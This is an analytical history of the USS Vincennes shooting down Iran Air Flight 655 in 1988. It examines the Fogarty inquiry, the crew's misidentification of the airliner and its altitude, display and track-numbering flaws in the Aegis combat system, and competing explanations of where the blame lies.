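# The USS Vincennes, Iran Air Flight 655 and the dispute over blaming Aegis

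## What happened on 3 July 1988 and what Aegis did

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz with two surface-to-air missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. The flight was a scheduled passenger service from Bandar Abbas, on Iran's southern coast, to Dubai. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was closing on him to attack. But Aegis, the ship's combat system of radar, computers, displays and missile control, had tracked the airliner correctly from the runway to impact, and its recordings contradict much of what the crew told Rogers. People have argued ever since about why a crew with correct data on its screens fired, and whether the crew or Aegis was at fault.

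Most of the evidence comes from the Navy's inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, which the US Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team built a timeline from the ship's data tapes and fitted testimony, radio recordings and logs to it. The tapes show what the radar measured and which buttons most operators pressed. The Navy could not extract the data for the consoles of the captain and his two senior officers, so the tapes don't show what those men called up on their screens. Fogarty's times are in Greenwich Mean Time, which the military marks with a Z. Iran was three and a half hours ahead.

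### The Gulf in the summer of 1988

Iran and Iraq were at war, and from 1984 both attacked merchant ships in the Persian Gulf, a campaign known as the tanker war. The United States began escorting Kuwaiti tankers in 1987. That May an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake. The United States then revised the rules of engagement for its commanders in the Gulf, emphasizing that they did not have to be shot at before responding. In April 1988, after an Iranian mine badly damaged another frigate, US forces attacked Iranian oil platforms. Iran scrambled F-4 fighters from Bandar Abbas during the fighting that followed.

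Military and civil aircraft shared the airfield at Bandar Abbas. On 25 June Iran moved at least one F-14 there, possibly two or three, and F-14s flew patrols from it every day up to 2 July. Intelligence reports warned of some unusual attack over the American holiday weekend of 4 July. Eighteen commercial air routes also covered at least half of the Gulf's navigable waters. One of them, Amber 59, ran from Bandar Abbas toward Dubai in a corridor 20 nautical miles wide.

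At about 0615Z on 3 July, Iranian Revolutionary Guard boats fired on a helicopter belonging to the Vincennes. The cruiser and the frigate Elmer Montgomery closed on the boats at high speed and opened fire at 0643Z. During the fight the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters, a finding that the Pentagon blanked out of the version of the investigation report it released that August. Four minutes after the ships opened fire, Flight 655, an Airbus A300, took off 27 minutes behind schedule and began a normal climb along airway Amber 59, almost straight toward them. The control tower had not warned the pilot about the battle.

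### What Aegis did and what it left to people

Aegis's radar detected an object. Its computers gave the object a track number, worked out its position, course, speed and altitude, and passed the track to other ships over a data link. Consoles and wall displays showed this information to the crew. Once the crew had decided to shoot, Aegis launched the missiles and guided them to the target.

Aegis did not identify types of aircraft. The radar operators could not tell a large contact from a small one, so an Airbus and an F-14 looked much the same to them. The ship's computers had one rule that could automatically label a track "assumed enemy", but it applied only to aircraft flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 knots or more. Flight 655 never came near that altitude or speed. People gave the flight every label that mattered, and the decision to fire belonged to the captain or, in his place, his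 tactical action officer.

The crew relied on IFF ("identification, friend or foe") to identify the aircraft. The ship sends a radio query, and the aircraft's transponder answers with a mode and a numerical code. Mode II is military, but both civil and military aircraft use Mode III, so a Mode III reply does not rule out a fighter. Flight 655 answered in Mode III with code 6760 from takeoff until the missiles struck. Its transponder also reported its altitude, which gave the ship a second measurement independent of its radar.

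Where Aegis displayed an aircraft's altitude matters a great deal to the later argument. An operator who selected ("hooked") a track saw its altitude, speed, range and IFF reply as text on a small panel of his console, the character read-out. The captain and his senior officers worked mainly from the large screen display, four wall panels each 42 inches square. It showed symbols on a map with course and speed, plus a short label that an operator could type in, but it could not show altitude in real time. To learn whether an aircraft was climbing, anyone following the battle on the wall had to look down at a console or rely on someone to tell him.

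Rogers relied on being told. The combat information center, the darkened heart of the ship where all this took place, worked as a chain of people talking over internal voice circuits:

- Console operators hooked tracks and read off their data. The identification supervisor among them queried transponders and reported what each contact appeared to be.
- The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, reported on tracks over a circuit that the senior officers could hear.
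- An anti-air warfare coordinator nominally ran the air side. Rogers had rearranged the room for duty in the Gulf, though, and this officer, who had not finished qualifying for the post, acted largely as a console operator.
- The air warfare adviser, call sign "Golf Whiskey", sat beside the captain, gathered the air reports and recommended what to do. He had served on the ship for five years. He also had to speak by radio to the task force commander in Bahrain, Rear Admiral Anthony Less.
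- Rogers himself did not normally use his character read-out, on the ground that his operators read theirs better than he could. On 3 July he kept his display and most of his attention on the boats.

The main voice circuit was meant for a handful of coordinators, but so many others had connected to it that day that its quality dropped and the crew had to keep switching between it and a second circuit.

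### Seven minutes

Free of anyone's memory, the Aegis tapes give the flight as follows.

| Time (Z) | Range from Vincennes (nautical miles) | Altitude (feet) | Speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0647 | 47 | 900 | not given |
| 0648 | 44 | 2,500 | 232 |
| 0650 | 34 | 6,160 | 334 |
| 0651 | 29 | 7,000 | about 350 |
| 0652 | 20 | about 10,000 | 360 |
| 0653 | 16 | 11,230 | 371 |
| 06:54:00 | 12 | 12,370 | 380 |
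| 06:54:22 (launch) | 10 | 12,950 | 385 |
| 06:54:43 (impact) | 8 | 13,500 | 383 |

At 0647Z the radar picked up the aircraft over the runway. An operator labeled it "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast, as standing orders required for every track coming out of Iran. The identification supervisor looked through the airline timetable at his console. Aegis first assigned the aircraft track number 4474. A minute later the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft over the data link as track 4131, and the computers matched the two tracks and kept 4131. The number 4474 soon reappeared on a different aircraft more than 100 miles away. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* traces one of the false reports that the airliner was descending to that reuse.

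The warnings began at 0649Z, when the aircraft was 40 miles away. The Vincennes sent five on the military distress frequency and four on the international distress frequency, which the Navy told its ships to use for airliners. The aircraft answered none of them. Fogarty thought the Airbus pilot was probably not listening because he was busy with the climb and with two air traffic control centers. The wording would not have helped him much either, since the ship addressed an "unidentified Iranian aircraft" at a certain course and speed, and later an "Iranian fighter". The crew's own transmissions showed the aircraft climbing, from 4,000 feet at 0649Z to 7,000 at 0651Z, then 9,000 and 10,000 at 0652Z.

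At 0650Z the identification supervisor announced a Mode II reply, code 1100, and a possible F-14. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that code. The tapes show only Mode III for Flight 655 at that moment, and according to an account quoted by the fact-checking site Snopes, all nine consoles following the airliner showed Mode III. But an operator labeled the track "F-14" on the wall display, and the air warfare adviser radioed Less that an Iranian F-14 was inbound at 32 miles. In the same minute a shell jammed in the forward gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information center.

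The adviser told Less at 0651Z that the Vincennes intended to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Less agreed but ordered a warning first. He had no usable data link and could not check the identification. At about this time, an officer in the room, who had watched the contact rise slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet, jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", Navy shorthand for a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. Nobody else disputed the F-14 label.

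The aircraft reached 20 miles at 0652Z, and Rogers held his fire. According to General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, who reviewed the findings, Rogers held back because the ship had detected none of the radar emissions expected from a fighter. Rogers instead ordered the crew to aim a fire-control radar at the contact. A military pilot might have noticed the beam and reacted, but airliners do not normally carry the equipment to detect one. The tapes show that the operators did not assign a radar to the contact until 0654Z, after the firing key had been turned.

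At 0653Z the Sides, whose captain had by then judged the aircraft no threat, sent the last warning on the international frequency. Fogarty found that the ranges and altitudes reaching Rogers were correct until about 06:53:45, when the aircraft was 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator began to report that the aircraft was descending. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first such report and the decision to fire.

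Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05, but the missiles did not launch immediately. The anti-air warfare coordinator had been pressing "engage" for some time while the console prompted him to select a weapon, and the missile operator had asked for a guidance radar more than 20 times without getting the authorization he needed. Three seconds after Rogers turned the key, the coordinator found the right button. The missile operator authorized firing at 06:54:19, and both missiles launched within four seconds. The first struck Flight 655 at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship and about three and a third miles west of the airway's centerline, well inside the corridor. Seven minutes and eight seconds had passed since detection. When Rogers decided to fire, he had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and forty seconds.

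### The first public account and its reversal

The Vincennes reported that it had destroyed an F-14. Within hours the task force knew that an Iranian airliner was overdue at Dubai, and Admiral Crowe spoke on television the same day. John Buche, a US diplomat, recalls in ADST's oral history collection *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) that he turned on his television for the Wimbledon final and found Crowe explaining the shootdown instead.

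Crowe's explanation was wrong on nearly every point that made the aircraft look hostile. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later compared his statements with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said the aircraft was flying at more than 500 miles an hour, diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal air corridor and giving electronic signs of an F-14. Fogarty found that it was slower, climbing and inside the corridor, and found no evidence that it had sent military transponder signals.

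The errors came from the ship, which reported that day that the contact was descending at 7,800 feet and 445 knots (about 510 miles an hour) with a Mode II reply. The tapes don't show the Airbus descending near 7,800 feet until half a minute after the missile hit it, when it was falling toward the sea.

In public, however, Crowe had said that Aegis tracked the aircraft at 520 miles an hour and 7,500 feet, descending toward the ship, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. If that had been true, a costly new system had tracked a climbing airliner as a diving fighter in one of its first battles, and the obvious explanation was a fault in the radar or the software. Outsiders could not know that the numbers had passed through several people before they reached the Pentagon. The tapes reached the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, within three days, and on 8 July its analysts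 described the radar data as excellent.

Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci and Crowe presented an unclassified version of the report at a briefing on 19 August, which the Los Angeles Times covered in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe still defended Rogers, saying he had acted reasonably with the time and information he had. But he reversed his position on Aegis, accepting in his written endorsement that the system had worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. He described the misreading of altitude as by far the most puzzling mistake of the day.

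## The Fogarty investigation: a sound system misread under stress

Mistaken reports that the airliner was descending had troubled the investigators in Bahrain for weeks before they puzzled Crowe. By the end of his hearings, Fogarty had tapes showing the airliner climbing steadily and testimony from several men who remembered it descending. He accepted the tapes and attributed much of the conflicting testimony to combat, which he thought had distorted what the crew saw and reported.

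### How the inquiry worked

General Crist appointed Fogarty on the day of the shootdown. Fogarty was director of policy and plans on Crist's staff at Central Command, so the command was investigating its own operation. He and five officers reached Bahrain on 5 July, began interviewing crews aboard the ships the next day, and held formal hearings from 13 to 19 July. The parties to the hearings were Rear Admiral Less, Rogers, and Rogers's air warfare adviser and tactical action officer. Fogarty signed his report on 28 July.

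Engineers from Dahlgren brought the data they had extracted to Bahrain and compared it with the operators' statements. The head of Dahlgren's Aegis office told Fogarty that the recordings were as good as any his analysts had worked with. The radar and the airliner's transponder both showed the aircraft climbing, and the transponder gave its altitude as 12,900 feet a few seconds before impact. Men aboard the Sides also remembered it climbing. Reuben Pitts, who led the data analysis, was still lecturing on the case two decades later. Johns Hopkins APL (2009) announced a talk in which he would counter "several of the myths" about it.

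Fogarty had to work without the flight recorder, the wreckage or a passenger list, which the United States had requested from Iran through diplomatic channels. Because the witnesses' accounts did not match the tapes, he asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist to assess whether the situation in the combat information center had affected the crew's ability to perceive and relay data. They arrived after the hearings had closed, so neither saw the witnesses testify.

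In the report that the US Department of Defense published, Fogarty called Aegis's performance excellent, wrote that it "functioned as designed", and found no equipment fault that had contributed to the shootdown. He added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. That left two errors to explain, the identification of the airliner as an F-14 and the reports that it was descending.

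### The F-14 label

The identification supervisor read IFF replies on a separate indicator, which picked up replies from around a distance he set with a control called a range gate. The gate did not follow a moving aircraft, even one he had hooked, so he had to shift it by hand.

The supervisor hooked Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas, with the gate on the airfield, and left the gate there for almost 90 seconds. At the speeds on the tapes, between 232 and 334 knots, the airliner would have flown 5.8 to 8.4 nautical miles in that time, so by the end he was querying a spot roughly that far behind it. If a military aircraft on the ground at the airfield answered in Mode II, the reply would appear on his indicator while his console still had Flight 655 selected.

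A transponder on the ground more than 40 miles away would normally be below the ship's horizon. But that morning a layer of air up to about 485 feet above the sea was trapping radio waves and carrying them much farther than usual. Fogarty thought the reply could have come from an F-14, an F-4 or a C-130 transport. An Iranian C-130 took off at about the time the ship fired its missiles. Nobody established which aircraft had sent the reply, and Crist said only that the explanation was plausible.

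The times also don't quite match. The supervisor hooked the airliner during the minute after 0647Z, so the 90 seconds ran out before 06:49:30, but Fogarty's timeline puts the Mode II announcement at 0650Z. The supervisor may have hesitated before speaking, or the time may be slightly wrong, since the investigators had to estimate when some events happened.

Several of the crew, including the air warfare adviser, believed that the ship's signals intelligence room had already reported an F-14, but the operator there denied it. Fogarty thought the room had probably raised the alarm anyway. Crist noted the denial and gave more weight to the identification supervisor's announcement.

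After hearing "Mode II", the tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III, but he went on calling it an F-14. Two other operators remembered seeing the Mode II code, one of them on his character read-out. The range gate cannot explain what that operator remembered, because the read-outs drew on replies that Aegis had matched to the track, and the tapes contain only Mode III for Flight 655. He may have been remembering the announcement. In early August, Pentagon officials were still saying that the airliner had sent both civilian and military signals, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet*.

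### The descent

The tactical information coordinator worried that the officers would forget the aircraft while they fought the boats, so he used "every open spot" on the voice circuit to update them. He testified, correctly, that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet when it was 15 miles away. He remembered its altitude staying the same until 11 miles and then falling. Crist gave the reported rate of descent as 1,000 feet per mile. In fact, the airliner climbed nearly 300 feet per mile over the last six miles before launch.

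Fogarty offered two explanations. The more famous is scenario fulfillment, in which a person who already believes a situation exists unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The coordinator was sure that an Iranian F-14 was heading for the ship and ignoring its warnings, and an attacking fighter might well dive. Fogarty also noted that the coordinator thought the anti-air warfare coordinator was inexperienced and weak, so he began to take the lead himself, and others accepted his reports.

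Crist favored this explanation. He reasoned that the coordinator could not have been reading from his read-out, because it would have shown a steady climb, and he blamed fatigue, stress and the tension of combat. The medical experts had been more cautious, writing that the concept "could be seen as applying in this case". Fogarty also used "appears" and "may", which later retellings tend to leave out.

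Fogarty's other explanation was an ordinary slip. In the excitement, the coordinator might have called out only ranges, which listeners took for altitudes, or he might have swapped the two numbers on his read-out. The numbers fit this explanation well. If someone calls "11, 10, 9" as an aircraft closes from 11 miles to nine, and a listener hears thousands of feet, the aircraft seems to lose exactly 1,000 feet per mile. The last correct altitude had been 11,000 feet, so "11" would sound like no change and "10" like the start of a dive. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet and 10 miles. He believed in the descent himself, which fits a misreading on his part better than a mishearing by the others. This is an inference from the numbers, though, and Fogarty called the slip only "entirely possible".

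The timing counts against the idea that ranges were mistaken for altitudes. At 380 knots, the airliner covered a mile every nine and a half seconds. The tapes show it 12 miles away at 06:54:00, and Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05, so it reached 11 miles at about that moment or a few seconds later. If the descent reports began at 11 miles, they came too late to influence him. If they began 20 to 30 seconds before his decision, as Fogarty concluded, the aircraft was then about 14 or 15 miles away. A range of 14 miles heard as an altitude of 14,000 feet would have sounded like a sudden climb from 11,000 feet.

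A recording could settle this, but there probably isn't one. Fogarty's list of the circuits that the ship was taping that day includes radio and coordination nets but neither of the two internal circuits over which the crew passed these reports. The descent calls survive only in what people remembered, and their memories went wrong in a striking way:

| Range (nautical miles) | Altitude at the time (feet) | Altitude remembered (feet) | Witness |
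|---|---|---|---|
| 38 to 40 | about 4,000 | 9,800 | air warfare adviser |
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 | an aircraft tracker |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 | combat systems coordinator |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 | an air controller |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 | the same aircraft tracker |

The early altitudes are too high and the late ones too low, so together they turn a climb into a dive. Scenario fulfillment could explain why the adviser remembered an airliner 40 miles away as being at more than twice its real height, which a mix-up of two numbers in the last half-minute would not. But hindsight could have produced the same pattern, because these men testified at least ten days afterward, when the ship had already reported a descent through 7,800 feet. Crowe also could not tell whether the three others who supported the coordinator's belief in a descent had reached it independently.

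### Whether the errors changed the outcome

Crist and Crowe both endorsed the report, and they disagreed about how much the errors mattered.

Crist thought the descent report "may have been pivotal". By his account, the air warfare adviser told Rogers as a fact that the aircraft had left its route, moved into an attack profile and begun to descend rapidly at increasing speed. The adviser could have checked this by glancing at his read-out. He testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable and had no reason to doubt. Crist wrote that the adviser's performance "leaves room for question". Crist also regretted, in hindsight, that Rogers had made an inexperienced officer the anti-air warfare coordinator, which removed a second check on reports from the consoles.

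Crowe doubted that either error had changed the outcome. Without the F-14 label, he argued, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He said a Mode III reply would not have cleared it either, since an attacker might use one as camouflage, and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still attack whether it was climbing or descending. Crowe blamed circumstances that he said Rogers could not control: the gun battle, the takeoff from a military airfield, the closing course, the lack of any telltale radar emissions, the unanswered warnings and the shortage of time. Carlucci similarly spoke of a "sense of inexorability" at the briefing that the Los Angeles Times covered.

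Crowe's first argument, that the F-14 label made no difference, is awkward because it depends on standing orders that already had the crew labeling every track from Iran as an assumed enemy. Crist's endorsement included a decision to correct the labeling order.

Rogers's behavior gives Crist some support on the descent. At 20 miles, Rogers already had permission to fire and believed that an unresponsive F-14 was approaching, yet he waited. He then heard that it was diving, but by then it had also come much closer. Iranian aircraft could launch Maverick missiles from as far as 13 miles, and Rogers testified that his defenses became less effective inside ten. He heard the descent report as his time to decide was running out, so nobody can say which made him fire. Still, Fogarty wrote elsewhere in his report that altitude was one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent,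 so it is hard to treat a false altitude as minor.

Fogarty and Crowe also differed over Iran. Fogarty wrote that Iran "must share the responsibility" for letting an airliner fly low near a battle. Crowe argued that Iran bore the principal responsibility because its boats had started the fight, and he called the airliner's failure to answer warnings significantly negligent. Fogarty's findings that the pilot was busy and the warnings were vague weaken the charge of negligence.

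Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy, and nobody faced discipline. Crist had given one officer, whose name the Pentagon blacked out, a non-punitive letter of censure, but Carlucci had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. Crowe argued that the officer was not culpable and that such a letter is meant to teach a lesson privately, which the publicity had made impossible. The US Department of Defense released his reasoning with the report.

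### How far stress explains it

The crew had reasons to be tense. They had never been in combat, the guns were firing, and the ship was heeling in a hard turn. The Christian Science Monitor reported that other American ships in the Gulf had prepared to fire on aircraft and identified them as civilian only just in time. Some officers thought an accident like the shootdown had been likely.

The Sides, whose crew followed the same aircraft, offers a rough comparison. Two of its men read the aircraft as a scheduled Iranian flight, and another remembered growing excitement and shouting about a commercial aircraft. Its captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet, which was about right. He judged the aircraft no threat after considering how close it would pass to his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar emissions and what earlier flights had done. But the Sides was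 18 miles away, was not fighting boats, and did not have the aircraft coming straight at it. The comparison shows that a crew could read the situation correctly, but it cannot separate the effect of stress from that of being the apparent target.

The missing data from the senior officers' consoles also leave a gap in the most important evidence. The claim that the adviser never looked at his read-out rests on his own testimony and on the fact that he would have seen his mistake if he had looked. Even for the other consoles, the tapes show which track a man had selected and what his read-out displayed, but not where he was looking.

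A broader objection is that stress is normal in battle, and a warship's crew and procedures are meant to work under it. Blaming the mistakes on stress therefore does not explain why the crew and procedures failed to catch them. Rochlin (1990), in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, approached the case this way, as a failure of control in a complex military system.

Fogarty himself wrote that handling both the air picture and the radio link to Less weakened the adviser's ability to judge the aircraft independently. That weakness existed before anyone opened fire, yet Fogarty still called the ship's battle doctrine sound. He recommended a stronger role for the anti-air warfare coordinator and a study of combat stress, which would consider psychological profiles for people in such jobs. Stress probably made the false reports more likely, and the lack of a second check let them reach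 the captain.

### The captain and the boats

Much of the stress came from a gun battle that Rogers had helped bring about. Critics have argued that the inquiry gave this too little attention.

At 0412Z the regional surface commander ordered the Vincennes north to investigate reports of boats threatening merchant ships. Huynh's *Assumed Hostile*, which cites *Newsweek*'s 1992 investigation "Sea of Lies" by John Barry and Roger Charles, describes an Omani officer radioing the cruiser to leave Omani waters because of its high-speed maneuvers. After the boats fired on his helicopter, Rogers closed on them. At 0639Z he asked for permission to open fire. Less asked him to verify that the boats were not leaving. Rogers's crew replied that they were closing, and permission came two minutes later.

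The rules of engagement barred American ships from Iranian waters, with an exception for pursuing an attacker that still posed an imminent threat. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, Less did not know that the Vincennes was already in Iranian waters when he agreed to the attack. Fogarty recorded the entry as a finding and concluded in general terms that Rogers had applied the rules properly, but he did not explain in his opinions how the exception covered this case. The inquiry examined the fight with the boats but gave the ship's position very little attention, and what little it said about the position did not appear in the public version.

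In September 1989, Commander David Carlson of the Sides wrote in the Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* that the Vincennes was too aggressive. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* reported his claim that other officers had nicknamed the cruiser "Robo Cruiser". Carlson had watched the ship for a month before the shootdown and wrote that restraint "was not her long suit". RealClearHistory's *Iran Airliner Shootdown* (2018) is harsher, portraying Rogers as a captain who had never been under fire, "longed to see action" and went looking for a battle.

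In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, published in *Proceedings* in 1993, David Evans attacked the official case from the airliner's perspective. He argued that only one warning, which the Sides sent about 40 seconds before the launch, was clear enough that the pilot could not have thought it was meant for someone else. He also stressed that the plane's transponder was sending an airliner's code. The code made an airliner likely but did not prove it, because Iranian military aircraft had used every IFF mode and sometimes followed the commercial routes.

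Carlson's evidence carries weight because he had seen the ship operate. But it explains the gun battle better than it explains the misread altitude, and Rogers did hold his fire when the aircraft crossed the 20-mile line he had set. The ship's position also matters because Crowe put the gun battle first among the things Rogers could not control, and critics argue that he could have controlled it.

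Before these critics wrote, Rogers had testified to Fogarty that he had been ready to break off and changed his mind only when the boats turned toward his ships. When he first faced the press, on the ship's return in October 1988, he said that he and his men were "devastated", defended what they had done, and put most of the blame on Iran, as the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Crew Gets Upbeat Welcome Home* reported. He gave up command in May 1989 in what Navy officials called a routine transfer. The Navy awarded him the Legion of Merit at the ceremony, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rogers Steps Down as Vincennes Skipper*.

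## Whether Aegis could work correctly and still share the blame

Crowe cleared Aegis but also asked the Navy to redesign part of it. He could do both because people who blame Aegis may mean that the equipment malfunctioned, that its design made mistakes easy, or that the ship, crew and machines failed as one system. The tapes are strong evidence against a malfunction, since the radar and the airliner's transponder both showed the plane climbing. But they cannot show whether better displays would have prevented the mistake, or whether the Navy had built a ship that its crew could not use properly in a fight near a busy coast. Fogarty's finding that Aegis functioned as designed also leaves open whether the design was good.

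### What the displays left out

Aegis had the airliner's altitude throughout, but the crew had to look for it. The US Department of Defense's published report lists eleven items on an operator's read-out, none of which showed whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. To work that out, the operator had to remember one altitude and compare it with the next while following other tracks and talking over the voice circuits.

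The wall display showed Rogers and his adviser the label "F-14", which was a colleague's guess, but not the altitude that might have made them doubt it. The panel in front of the adviser also showed airway Amber 59 as a single line, slightly west of the true centerline, instead of a corridor 20 miles wide. Rogers thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles off the centerline. But he had also noticed that airliners in the Gulf usually kept close to the centerline, so a better map might not have reassured him.

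Fogarty recommended that the Navy reconsider the large screen display so that it could show altitude. He also wanted the Navy to find out why the internal voice circuits degraded under load, and to review how it trained IFF operators. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, lists Fogarty's further recommendation to make the IFF range gate follow the aircraft an operator had selected.

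After he and Carlucci watched a partial reconstruction of the shootdown at an Aegis mock-up on Wallops Island, Virginia, Crowe went further and wrote that a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest. He wanted the vital data on the wall so that senior officers would not have to keep shifting attention between displays. He also suggested a cue marking an aircraft as "ascending" or "descending".

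It is hard to say how much these changes would have helped. The adviser did not check the correct altitude on the console directly in front of him, so he might have missed it on the wall too. Rogers had set his own display for the fight with the boats. But a word such as "ascending" is harder to misread than a number. If the tactical information coordinator confused range with altitude, as Fogarty thought possible, the wall display would have shown immediately that he was wrong, and anyone watching it could have corrected him. An altitude cue would not have corrected the F-14 label, which probably came from the misplaced range gate.

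Fogarty also wrote that the Navy's tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones were poorly matched to the Gulf because they had been designed mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons could often reach farther and react faster than its sensors could evaluate a target. Crowe agreed that operating close to an airfield eroded Aegis's advantages, but he blamed geography. He still supported sending an Aegis cruiser because he considered it the best defense against Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles. Geography explains why the crew had so little time, but it is a weak defense of the displays, because a crew with less time has more need of an altitude it can read at a glance.

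### The track number 4474

Rogers came to believe that his crew had seen a real aircraft descending, but not Flight 655. Dotterway, a US Air Force captain, interviewed Rogers and set out his account in detail. The account depends on how ships sharing a data link number the aircraft they detect. Each ship has its own block of numbers, so that everyone on the link can refer to an aircraft in the same way.

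Aegis had replaced the airliner's first track number, 4474, with the 4131 that the Sides was using, a number from outside that ship's assigned block. According to Dotterway, it did this automatically, without alerting the operators. The US destroyer Spruance then happened to assign 4474 to an American carrier-based A-6 attack plane over the Gulf of Oman. When the British warship Manchester joined the data link, the A-6's track appeared on the Vincennes's system.

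As the airliner neared 20 miles, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" He did not know that the airliner's number had changed. By his account, an operator typed 4474 into a keypad instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen, which called up the A-6. The answer was that the contact was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

The tapes support part of this. In the minute after 0652Z, one operator selected track 4474 for five seconds. His read-out showed an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Rogers's question and the answer to it are known only from recollection.

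The track-number explanation requires only that the number 4474 belonged to two aircraft in succession, and Fogarty's timeline shows that it did. His conclusion that no data-link crossover had occurred does not rule this out, because he was denying that two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at the same time. Roberts, who had supervised Dotterway's thesis, relays Rogers's claim that Fogarty's team received a briefing on the matter (*Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, 1992). She found no evidence that the team had used the briefing in the final report.

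Dotterway tested the idea by plotting altitude against range for 15 points from the tapes, using the numbers in Fogarty's report. The correlation was weak (−0.293) with the point for track 4474 included, but −0.997 without it. The remaining points fell almost on a straight line, with altitude rising as range fell. She did the same with the altitudes that the crew remembered. She concluded that the crew had failed to tell two aircraft apart, and that eight of them had not simply misread the airliner's altitude under stress.

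The important question is whether the crew mistook the second aircraft's data for the airliner's, and the correlations do little to answer it. An aircraft 110 miles away will obviously not fit the path of one approaching from 47 miles, and nobody disputes that the second aircraft existed.

The reported speed is the best evidence that somebody mistook track 4474's data for the airliner's. The ship's report after the shootdown gave the target's speed as 445 knots. Track 4474 was moving at 448 knots, while the airliner never exceeded 385 before the missiles hit it. A mix-up of range and altitude could not have produced the 445-knot figure. The operator's read-out showed 11,900 feet when the airliner was at about 10,000 feet. That reading is also close to the 12,000 feet that one of the aircraft trackers later remembered. Anyone who saw or heard the higher figure first, and then the airliner's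 true altitude, could have concluded that it was coming down.

Several facts count against the track number as the main explanation:

- The published timeline shows only one operator selecting the second aircraft, for five seconds. Eight men could not all have read its altitude from their own consoles in that time.
- Track 4474 dropped out of the system 40 seconds after the operator selected it, so it had gone by about 06:53:45. Fogarty found that the altitudes reaching Rogers were still correct until about then.
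- The tactical information coordinator, who made most of the descent reports, remembered that the number had changed to 4131 while the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away.
- The read-out for track 4474 also gave a range of 110 miles, which an operator would have had to overlook.

The tactical action officer of the Sides also misremembered the airliner's flight, although his ship had no mix-up with a second aircraft over track number 4474 to explain the error. He remembered the airliner leaving Bandar Abbas at about 10,000 feet and 400 knots, but the tapes recorded it at 2,500 feet and 232 knots a minute after detection.

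Rogers also cited a Navy medical team that spent three days with his crew and left on 7 August, after Fogarty had signed his report. According to Rogers's memoir, as quoted by Roberts, the team called it "highly implausible" that five or more men would misperceive the same data in the same way. But the men's beliefs may not have been independent, because they shared voice circuits on which the coordinator was reporting a descent with growing urgency. The objection would be strong if each man had read the altitude for himself.

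*The Vicennes incident*, a later Naval Postgraduate School paper, treats the track number only as "one possible explanation", and Dotterway herself called it one small piece of a complex puzzle. That seems about right. The second aircraft may have led someone to think the contact was fast and descending, but it cannot easily explain the calls in the last half-minute. If the change of track number did contribute, it is the plainest design fault in the case, because Aegis had renumbered an approaching aircraft without alerting the people using the system.

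### Ship, crew and machine as one system

Rochlin, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the Navy's inquiry had asked too narrow a question. The Navy traditionally holds a ship's captain responsible for everything that happens aboard, so the inquiry concentrated on whether Rogers had acted reasonably with the information he had. Rochlin wanted to know why that information was so wrong. His argument runs as follows:

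1. A warship exists to make and carry out correct decisions in battle. People should therefore judge the ship, crew and equipment together, by their result.
2. Battle always brings stress and confusion, so a ship that cannot decide correctly under those conditions has failed as a weapons system, however well its radar works.
3. People can deal with a changing situation by managing it or by controlling it, a distinction he took from the scholar Martin Landau. A manager accepts uncertainty and keeps correcting a rough picture, as an outfielder does while drifting back under a fly ball. A controller fits information into a model and acts to keep events on a planned course, which works only if the model is right.
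4. Advanced weapons systems push crews toward control. On aircraft carriers, Rochlin's research group had watched equipment feed information to a tactical action officer, who assembled the whole picture. On the Vincennes, he argued, the missile system came first and the captain mainly decided whether to let it fire, which made him "an authority rather than an expert".
5. Crews who work this way get little practice at building other explanations quickly, or at noticing when their own picture is wrong. The Vincennes crew therefore reacted to the aircraft within the script they were already following.

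Rochlin concluded that the Vincennes had failed as a system. He compared the Navy's satisfaction with its hardware to saying that an operation succeeded but the patient died. He also thought the shootdown might never have happened without Aegis.

The first two steps are hard to reject. A ship that kills 290 people by mistake has failed at something it exists to do, even if every component worked. But this conclusion depends mostly on what counts as failure, and it does not identify what went wrong in the system. The claim about control would explain what went wrong, but the evidence for it is weaker. Rochlin's group had watched carriers in training and exercises, never in combat, and he inferred how the Vincennes worked largely from Fogarty's report.

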